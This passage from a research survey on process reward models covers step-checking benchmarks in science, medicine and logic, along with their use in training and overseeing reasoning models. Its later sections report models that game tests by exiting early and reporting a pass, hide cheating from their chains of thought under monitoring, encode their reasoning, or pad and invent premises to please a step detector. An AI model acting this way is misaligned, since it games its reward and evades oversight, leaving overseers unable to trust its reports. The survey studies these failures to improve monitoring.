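| Chemistry | 40.8 | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| Biology | 33.6 | 44.3 | 61.6 |
| Computer science | 46.2 | 23.3 | 69.4 |
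| Deductive | 36.7 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| Inductive | 35.8 | 39.3 | 76.0 |
| Abductive | 8.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 |
| Analogical | 49.4 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Mixed | 36.7 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| Average of the nine | 37.4 | 34.1 | 63.8 |

The best PRM scores 41 points lower on the nine other subjects than on mathematics, and the best critic scores 20 points lower. Extended reasoning doesn't close the gap. It raised GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 80.1 on mathematics and from 50.1 to 58.9 on the other subjects, but barely changed Gemini's score on either.

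VersaPRM beats every mathematics PRM of similar size on average, but its advantage is uneven. In chemistry, it improved majority voting by 7.46 points, while the PRM trained on PRM800K improved it by 2.00. On LSR-Ben's chemistry chains, however, VersaPRM had an F1 score of 22.4, while the PRM trained on PRM800K scored 27.3. This comparison is noisy because Sun and colleagues set VersaPRM's threshold for each subject using only 40 chains. Still, it suggests that better voting results don't prove a PRM is better at finding faults. VersaPRM may even have had an unfair advantage in the sciences, because its training questions also came from MMLU-Pro.

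#### Misses and false alarms

In the faulty chains, a checker can flag a step before the first real error, pass the first real error, or name the right step. These are the shares for four of the better checkers:

| Checker | Flagged too early | Passed the faulty step | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 26.7% |
| VersaPRM | 19.6% | 54.4% | 26.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 24.3% | 24.4% | 51.3% |
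| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 40.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to overlook errors while prompted models tend to report too many. The evidence that PRMs overlook errors is strong. The best four PRMs missed 52.7% of first errors on average, about twice the 26.6% for the best four critics. A checker that flags a step too early can't be counted as missing the real error, but the gap remains when such chains are excluded. Among the faulty chains that each model did not flag too early, the Qwen PRM missed the error in 68%, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 missed it in just under a third.

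The evidence for the second half is weaker. The critics flagged too early in 28.6% of faulty chains and the PRMs in 22.7%, but without GPT-5.5 the critics' average would be about 24%. Gemini wrongly flags no more sound chains than the Qwen PRM does, passing an average of 87% of them across the nine subjects, compared with the PRM's 82%.

### Clinical reasoning

A chain about a patient can fail by leaving something out, such as an allergy check or a second possible diagnosis. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such faults with 6,500 medical questions. Each question comes with a sound chain and an altered copy, for a total of 113,910 labelled steps. Medical experts wrote some of the sound chains, and language models wrote the rest. Other models inserted errors of 14 types, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one altered chain, one step contains an invented blood-test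 result that later steps rely on, but the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis.

Two physicians who independently labelled the same chains agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. The researchers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 questions that failed this vote. The test set may therefore lack the cases in which a physician finds a fault but the models do not.

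GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 prompted critics, with 75.4 on PRMScore, the measure from PRMBench. In the altered chains, it caught 79% of faulty steps but also flagged about a quarter of the sound steps. A PRM that the researchers trained from Qwen3-8B on 6,870 similar questions scored 86.6. It flagged the first faulty step, with no earlier false alarm, in 89% of altered chains, and raised a false alarm in 2% of sound chains.

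The trained PRM's recall varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong number or dose | 97.5% |
| Dismissing alternatives | 96.8% |
| Considering too few diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Omitting a safety check | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | 67.2% |
| Omitting a prerequisite step | 53.4% |

S3 most resembles the errors of dismissing alternatives, which the PRM nearly always caught. The PRM failed to catch almost half of the missing prerequisites, which leave nothing on the page to object to. Including examples of an error type in the training set raised recall by 7 points for missing prerequisites and by 20 for missing safety checks, compared with training sets of the same size that lacked that type.

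These high scores may not hold for mistakes that models make on their own. The altered chains average more than three faulty steps out of fewer than ten, and inserting the errors seems to leave traces in the wording. A simple word-frequency classifier, given only a single step, distinguished faulty steps from sound ones with an AUROC of 75, where 50 is chance. Similar cues gave away the labels in the natural language inference datasets.

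The medical PRM also helped little in choosing answers. With 64 solutions to each question, weighted voting beat majority voting in all six comparisons, but by only 0.24 to 1.10 points. Only one gain was statistically significant. Best-of-64 did worse than majority voting in five of the six comparisons.

#### Transfer in both directions

Zheng, Wang and colleagues report that step checking transfers better from medicine to mathematics than from mathematics to medicine. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.1 on ProcessBench but detects only 31.7% of faulty steps in the clinical chains, and the PRM trained on PRM800K detects 4.7%. The medical PRM scores 55.3 on ProcessBench, up from 10.8 before its medical training, although it was not trained on any mathematical step labels.

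Part of that rise probably has little to do with medicine. Before training, Qwen3-8B had to give its verdicts as plus and minus signs in a format it had never practised, and changing the prompt alone raised its score from 2.0 to 10.8. When Sun and colleagues prompted the same model as an ordinary critic, it scored 59.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above the medical PRM. Medical training may mostly have taught Qwen3-8B to report mathematical errors it could already recognise.

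The base model matters for the same reason. A PRM trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the same medical data scored slightly higher on the clinical chains, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. The asymmetry could come from comparing a general base model that knows mathematics with a specialised one that knows less medicine. A fair test would train one base model separately on mathematics and on medicine, then test each version on the other subject.

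### From symbolic logic to mathematics

If following from premises is a general skill, a PRM could learn it from abstract logic, where software can supply perfect labels. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested this idea as follows:

1. A program builds a chain of logical steps, and a prover confirms that each follows from the ones before.
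2. The program corrupts one step, for example by treating "either A or B but not both" as "A or B or both".
3. For most types of error, the prover checks that the corrupted conclusion can't be derived from the earlier steps. For others, such as a missing prerequisite, the program checks that the step breaks a rule about direction or order.
4. The program works out the later steps again as if the corrupted step were true.
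5. A language model turns both chains into stories in ordinary English.

Step 4 produces propagated errors like S4, and the training labels mark all of them as wrong.

Chi and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B on these chains and tested it on ProcessBench. Its average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still well below the 31.5 of the early Math-Shepherd PRM. As with the medical PRM, some of the gain may come from learning the output format. The errors in the training chains also differ from most mathematical mistakes, with 54% of the examples involving confusion between "and", "or" and "either … or" and only 4% involving a missing prerequisite.

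Chi and Wang also used their PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions on seven logic and language tasks. They report an average of 0.591 for the Llama PRM and 0.574 for majority voting, but the seven majority-voting scores they list average 0.609, so majority voting did better. The PRM based on Qwen 2.5 7B beat majority voting by 0.615 to 0.540.

They then gave current models 100 of their English chains. Gemini 3.1 labelled 94% of steps correctly but identified the first error in 83% of chains, and GPT-5's figures were 87% and 58%. The researchers take this gap as evidence that finding the first error is a distinct skill. Much of the gap could be arithmetic, because identifying the first error requires judging that step and every step before it correctly.

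### What could explain the gap

The drops of 41 and 20 points can't be attributed to subject matter alone, because LSR-Ben and ProcessBench also differ in other ways. LSR-Ben's chains average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 for ProcessBench. LSR-Ben's annotators had bachelor's degrees rather than doctoral-level training. The benchmarks also used different mixes of models to write the chains and different models to divide them into steps. ProcessBench has been available since 2024, so developers have had time to improve their PRMs on it.

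Other subjects are less formal than mathematics, but that does not fully explain why step checking is harder in them. Of the nine categories, Gemini scored lowest on deductive problems (48.3), although they are the closest to mathematical proof, and highest on inductive problems (76.0).

#### Chain length

The deductive chains are also the longest, averaging 21.1 steps, compared with 10.7 for the inductive ones. Across the nine subjects, average chain length correlates with Gemini's F1 at about −0.80. Nine subjects is a small sample, but length could plausibly explain much of the variation in Gemini's scores. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps would pass 87% of sound chains at ProcessBench's average length and 76% at LSR-Ben's.

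Length doesn't explain the Qwen PRM's results, since its F1 has almost no correlation with average length (about 0.09). The model passes 83% to 94% of sound chains outside the inductive problems. It does worse on faulty chains, where it locates the error only 27% of the time.

#### Missing knowledge

A checker can't reject a false claim about an enzyme without information about what the enzyme does. In LSR-Ben, the best four PRMs missed 67% of the knowledge errors and 51% of the logical ones, while the best four critics missed 29% and 25%. Zeng and colleagues found that VersaPRM did worse when built on a Qwen mathematics model than on Llama, which they attribute to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

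A lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. The Qwen PRM scored only 36.7 on the deductive problems, which exclude outside knowledge by design. A checker that misses half of the logical errors is failing at its main task.

#### Noisy labels

The modest agreement among REVEAL's annotators suggests that step labels are harder to get right outside mathematics. *HLE-Verified*, a 2026 review of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, found a similar divide in worked explanations. It judged about 66% of the mathematics explanations invalid. In engineering and in the humanities and social sciences, it judged hardly any invalid but left roughly three-quarters "uncertain".

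Noisy training labels make step checkers less accurate. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained their medical process reward model without the physicians' corrections to the labels, the share of faulty steps it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound chains in which it raised false alarms rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

Noise in test labels also lowers scores, even for a perfect checker. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports a first-error F1 of 49.5 for a small PRM trained and tested on chains from the same 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. A version that learned only whether each chain contained a fault reached 46.0, so detailed step labels added little. But the labels appear to come from Zeng and colleagues' model, and a perfect checker would often disagree with them.

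#### Different standards of support

Mathematical training data contains almost no steps that are reasonable but not certain. A PRM trained on it might therefore reject good defeasible reasoning, and results on the inductive problems give some evidence of this. The Qwen PRM passes only 30.5% of the sound inductive chains, by far its lowest rate in any subject. None of the 11 mathematics PRMs that Sun and colleagues tested passes more than 44%, and VersaPRM passes 48.5%. Gemini passes 83%, so a checker can recognise most of these chains as sound.

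Inferring a rule from a few examples is never certain, so a checker that accepts only proven steps will flag it. But the PRMs may also misjudge steps because problems about lists of numbers are unfamiliar, and the benchmark doesn't record why they flagged a step. Either way, Sun and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs overlook errors doesn't hold for these problems, where PRMs mostly err by flagging correct steps.

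If the format is the problem, more varied training data should fix it. If the standard is the problem, the training labels have to distinguish "the reminders probably helped" from S3, and someone has to decide how much evidence each needs. To test whether the standard is the problem, researchers could give a PRM pairs of chains with the same premises, one ending in a cautious conclusion and the other in an overstated one. A PRM that had learned only the standard of mathematical proof would reject both.

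None of these direct tests includes law, history or philosophy. The evidence for those subjects comes from picking answers to multiple-choice and exam questions. The nearest direct evidence on everyday argument is the Scheme Foils study, in which a fallacy classifier flagged many sound arguments. A PRM may do better or worse than that classifier on a chain of legal reasoning, but finding out would require lawyers to label each step.

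## Using detectors to train and oversee reasoning models

A reviewer who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model writes a 100-step chain with 3 faulty steps, and a detector catches 80% of faulty steps but also flags 10% of sound ones. On average, it raises

0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 97 = 2.4 + 9.7 = 12.1 flags

Only 2.4 of these, or about 20%, are right.

The detector still saves work, because the reviewer can look closely at 12 steps instead of 100, and fewer than 1% of the unflagged steps are faulty. At these rates, checking a flag is worthwhile if the harm from missing a fault would be more than five times the burden of the check. This is easily true for a drug dose and probably false for a homework exercise. But about four flags out of five will be false, so the reviewer may get into the habit of rejecting them. Even if the reviewer checks every flag correctly,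 the chain may still contain faults. If the detector's misses are independent, it has only about an even chance (0.8³ = 51%) of catching all three.

Reducing false alarms would help the reviewer much more than improving recall. If the detector caught every faulty step, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 20% to 24%. If it flagged 1% of sound steps instead of 10%, that share would rise to 71%. Requiring two detectors with the original error rates to agree would raise it from 20% to 66% if their mistakes were independent, but the pair would catch only 64% of the faults. An 80% catch rate is also optimistic for many PRMs, given their overcredit bias.

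A single flag is even less useful as an automatic trigger. False alarms accumulate as a chain gets longer, so a program that stopped an agent at the first flag would stop almost every 100-step chain, including the sound ones.

### Validity and faithfulness

A correct flag means that a step doesn't follow from what the chain provides. It doesn't show whether the chain reflects how the model reached its answer, a property researchers usually call faithfulness. Pham and colleagues call it process faithfulness to distinguish it from context faithfulness. GRACE measures context faithfulness, which is whether the source passages support a step.

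A chain can be valid without being faithful. Suppose a prompt about the clinic includes a note that the expected answer is "yes, it earned its bonus". A model might answer yes because of the note, then write S1 and S2 without mentioning it. The argument is still valid, but it isn't why the model gave that answer. An invalid chain can also be faithful. If a model credits the reminders only because they came first, S3 accurately records its bad reasoning.

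Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it acknowledged the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' explainer *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). If the written argument is sound, leaving out the hint does not create a non sequitur for a detector to flag.

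A reasoning step can be both invalid and unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues report that models working on hard mathematics problems sometimes used subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer look rigorously proven. They call these unfaithful illogical shortcuts. A validity detector could flag such a step, which would be a reason to suspect that the model didn't reach its answer through the reasoning it wrote. The flag wouldn't prove this, because a model can also make an ordinary mistake and rely on it.

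### Right answers with invalid chains

Measuring how often right answers come with invalid chains requires a reliable way to check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, the model has to find the number of organs in a salt marsh from statements about the manatees there and the organs each one has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so 21 + 18 = 16.

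The program checks four things:

- The chain defines every quantity before using it.
- Each step uses the right inputs.
- The arithmetic is correct.
- The chain ends with the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on valid chains for problems that needed up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several levels of difficulty. These are the results for their main model:

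| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid chain | Invalid chains that pass the surface checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column covers only chains with correct answers. The surface checks look for broken syntax, undefined quantities and wrong arithmetic, so they need only the chain. The invalid chains that pass these checks fail only when the program compares them with the problem. A checker without access to the problem would therefore miss more than half of the invalid chains even at the hardest level.

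The 31.6% figure represents 750 chains, not all of which contain a non sequitur. The program couldn't parse 352 of them, which is a formatting failure. Another 384, about 16% of all the correct answers at that level, were well formed but failed the comparison with the problem. Nearly all of those used the wrong input at some step.

Even some of these steps may be good inferences. In 234 of the 384 chains, the mistake left the value unchanged, for example because the model used a different quantity that happened to be equal. In the researchers' example, a step adds the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands. Both are 21, and the problem states that they are equal, so the substitution is valid. In another 119 chains, the model computed a wrong value but later multiplied it by zero, which removed the error. With only 23 possible values, coincidences and zeros are common,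 so mistakes probably cause fewer wrong answers here than in ordinary arithmetic.

The program also doesn't check which operation combines two quantities, so a chain can add where it should multiply and still pass. At the hardest level, 109 chains passed every check but led to wrong answers.

The models were trained only on valid chains and had no incentive to hide anything, yet the share of right answers with invalid chains rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the problems became harder than those in training. Training for twice as long barely changed the result. An overseer who found sound reasoning behind right answers on familiar problems would have been wrong to assume the same of harder ones.

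In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled the words at the start of each training chain. With the lightest scrambling, the resulting model was as accurate as the original, even on the hardest problems, although none of its chains was valid. With heavier scrambling, a model still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no chain. A chain can therefore help a model without being a valid argument, although the intact later part of the chain may account for much of this benefit.

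Puduppully and colleagues tested whether reasoning chains were valid, not whether they reflected the model's internal reasoning. They point out that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its written chain is invalid. Their models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than current systems, and they write that the figures shouldn't be applied directly to frontier models.

### The case for reading chains of thought

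Many safety researchers want to use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that overseers can read chains for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledge that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. In *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan describe the chain of thought as a window into a model's reasoning that developers must try to keep open.

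There is evidence that reading a model's reasoning chain helps a monitor catch cheating. Models sometimes cheat by quitting a set of software tests early so that the result looks like a pass. In 2025 research by OpenAI, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the chain caught 95%, according to Naru News.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why reasoning chains are informative: today's standard architecture forces models to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models are bad at suppressing information even when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) supports the second reason with tests of frontier models.

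The iGSM results don't contradict this case. If a model writes "the tests are too hard, so I'll exit early and report a pass", a monitor can detect the plan to cheat even if the rest of the chain is poorly argued. The results also give some support to the claim that hard tasks require written reasoning. Models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on chains from unrelated problems answered nearly all the shortest problems correctly, but on the longest they did little better than they would have by always answering zero.

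The results do count against a stronger use of chains, in which an overseer infers from a plausible derivation that the model solved the problem that way. As Puduppully and colleagues put it, "a trace being necessary does not make it correct". A non sequitur detector can help by showing that the derivation fails. If it finds nothing wrong, the overseer learns something about the argument but little about the model's motives.

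Both uses depend on the reasoning appearing in the text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), TechCrunch relayed a report in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. One threat to monitoring that Korbak lists is a shift towards reasoning that never appears as words. Such a shift would also limit step checkers, because they can judge only the steps a model writes down.

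### Rewarding sound steps

Developers can also use a detector during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and a program rewards the better attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a right answer reached through S3 gets the same reward as one reached through sound steps. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, who had people label errors in solutions to grade-school problems. Rewarding answers led to about as many wrong answers as rewarding steps did, but to more right answers reached through wrong steps.

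Pham and colleagues tested a step reward with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of chains for each question and learns by comparing them. Each chain gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Each chain receives a task reward from 0 to 1 for how well its answer matches the reference answer. It also receives a step reward, which is the share of its steps that a small scoring model accepts. Training makes chains with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

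Suppose a group has two chains about whether the clinic earned its bonus, and both correctly answer yes. One contains only S1 and S2, while the other has all four steps. With the task reward alone, both chains get 1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If the scorer accepts S1 and S2 and rejects S3 and S4, the total rewards become 2.0 and 1.5. With a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the model less likely to add S3.

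Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. Two answers with totals of 2.0 and 1.9 would get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if their totals were further apart. So when all the answers in a group are equally good, one false alarm can have as much effect as several real faults.

Pham and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model, then had two larger models judge what percentage of the steps were faithful to the source passages:

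| Model | Judge | Before training | Task reward | Task and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Qwen | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.7B | Gemma | 68.2 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| 4B | Qwen | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4B | Gemma | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 8B | Qwen | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8B | Gemma | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.8 |

For the smallest model, the task reward alone improved the answers but made the steps worse. Adding the step reward more than reversed the decline. The effect was much smaller for the larger models, and at 4B the task reward alone didn't harm the steps.

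The judges are not independent of the reward, because they come from the same two families, Qwen and Gemma, as the models that labelled the scorer's training data. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was itself a labeller. If the judges and labellers make the same mistakes, training could exploit them and both judges' scores would still improve. Human labels on a sample of the trained models' chains would help show whether the improvement is real.

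A model could also raise its step score by padding. If the scorer accepts two of the four steps in the clinic chain, the step reward is 0.5. Adding six sentences that restate the premises raises it to 8/10 = 0.8, even though S3 and S4 remain. The judges' percentages are averages over steps, so padding would raise them too.

The answers provide better evidence because neither judge scored them. Adding the step reward to the task reward raised the 1.7B model's answer score from 53.5 to 56.0 on exam questions and from 39.1 to 40.1 on Wikipedia questions. The larger models also improved on both, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. These modest gains suggest that the step reward did more than teach the models to get higher ratings from the scorer.

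#### When step rewards didn't help

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had no such success. They wanted models to draw a conclusion only when the premises entail it, and otherwise to abstain. One of their two datasets consists of puzzles in which each sentence relates the prices of two restaurant dishes. They removed a sentence needed for the solution from half the puzzles, so the right answer to those was "Unknown". In the other dataset, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

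The researchers tried many kinds of step reward. They divided chains into steps by sentence, by line break or with explicit tags, and rewarded the reasoning either separately from the answer or together with it. The rewards came from language model judges, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None was effective for any of the three small Qwen models on either dataset. The researchers found it extremely difficult to design a reward for each step, and any plausible design suited only one kind of task. They report no scores for these attempts, so it isn't clear how close any came to working.

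Pham and colleagues may have done better because their scorer was trained on thousands of labelled chains on the same kinds of question, and because their models could already answer many of the questions, whereas Liu and colleagues' models got fewer than 10% of the price puzzles right before training. Results also varied within Ji and colleagues' study, where a reward for closing gaps in evidence improved one small model and made another worse.

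When Liu and colleagues trained three models with the task reward alone, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which gave them a score of exactly 50%. A model that does this never draws an unsupported conclusion, but it is useless. The researchers then added a correct worked solution to every group of chains, so that at least one chain in each group earned a high reward. This raised the 1.7B model's accuracy to 99.3%, though the other two reached only 66% and 61%.

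Unanswerable questions can also discourage non sequiturs without a step detector. A developer could remove every statement that links the clinic to the network, ask whether the clinic earned its bonus, and reward the answer "the information doesn't settle it". A model that assumed the clinic belonged to the network would answer wrongly and lose the reward. This works only if someone can be sure that the question is unanswerable, which is much easier for an artificial puzzle than for a diagnosis.

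### Learning to write steps that only look valid

When a detector's score is part of the reward, training favours whatever raises the score. Fixing the reasoning is one way to do that. A model that keeps losing reward for S3 could learn to write "the reminders may have contributed to the fall" instead. But it could also learn to do any of the following:

- invent a premise, such as "nothing else changed between February and April", from which S3 follows
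- use wording that the detector tends to trust, such as "the records confirm that"
- leave S3 out but still rely on it when choosing an answer

This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because it produces many variants by chance and training reinforces the ones that score well. A detector that checks every premise against the source should catch the invented premise, but a detector that tests only whether each step follows would accept it. With the third option, the written reasoning contains no faulty step for a detector to find.

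Training can change which kinds of mistakes a model makes, so a detector's recall before training is a poor guide to its recall afterwards. Suppose the detector always catches one kind of faulty step, which makes up 80% of the model's faulty steps, and always misses the other 20%. Its recall is then 80%. If training eliminates the first kind, recall falls to zero, whether the model now makes far fewer mistakes or has replaced the first kind with the second and makes as many as before.

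The best-known measurements concern detectors of misbehaviour, not of non sequiturs. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, penalising bad reasoning in the chain led to cheating with benign-looking chains, as Puduppully and colleagues summarise it. Naru News adds that the cheating became less common but continued, while mentions of it disappeared from the chain. Puduppully and colleagues cite two related results:

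- McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised particular strings of text, and models learned to encode their reasoning.
- Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained models only on documents describing a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the chain.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning chains harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence on this as inconsistent.

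None of these experiments trained a model against a validity detector and then had people count the non sequiturs the detector missed. The closest result is Feng and colleagues' rewriting test, in which feedback from a solver helped a model's chains pass verification but hardly improved its answers. Training a model to pass verification could presumably have the same effect.

Step rewards could also weaken the monitoring that Korbak and colleagues recommend. In GRACE's example of a film director's place of death, the step that infers he died in Rome begins with a statement that no passage gives the answer. An overseer would want to see that statement. If a step reward penalises the whole step, the model might learn to look for better evidence, or to write "he died in Rome" without the statement.

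For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. In Puduppully and colleagues' summary, Shah and Dragan similarly argue that a chain is valuable because training has made it useful for reaching the answer, not because of how it looks. A reward for sound steps falls between rewarding usefulness and rewarding appearance, because sound steps help reach the answer but the reward depends on how they look to a detector.

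A developer who uses step rewards can also score the model's reasoning with a second detector that doesn't contribute to the reward. If the training detector's scores rise much faster than the second one's, the model is probably exploiting weaknesses in the training detector. The second detector should come from a different model family and learn from different labels, because otherwise the two may share weaknesses.

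People also need to read some of the steps that the detector didn't flag. In the 100-step chain, the detector raised about 12 flags and missed 0.6 faults on average, so about one in 147 unflagged steps was faulty. Suppose training then replaces all three faults with ones that the detector can't detect. The roughly 10 remaining flags are all false alarms, though the drop from 12 could look like progress, and about one in 30 unflagged steps is now faulty. In a random sample of 300 unflagged steps, a careful reader would find about two faults before the change and ten after it.
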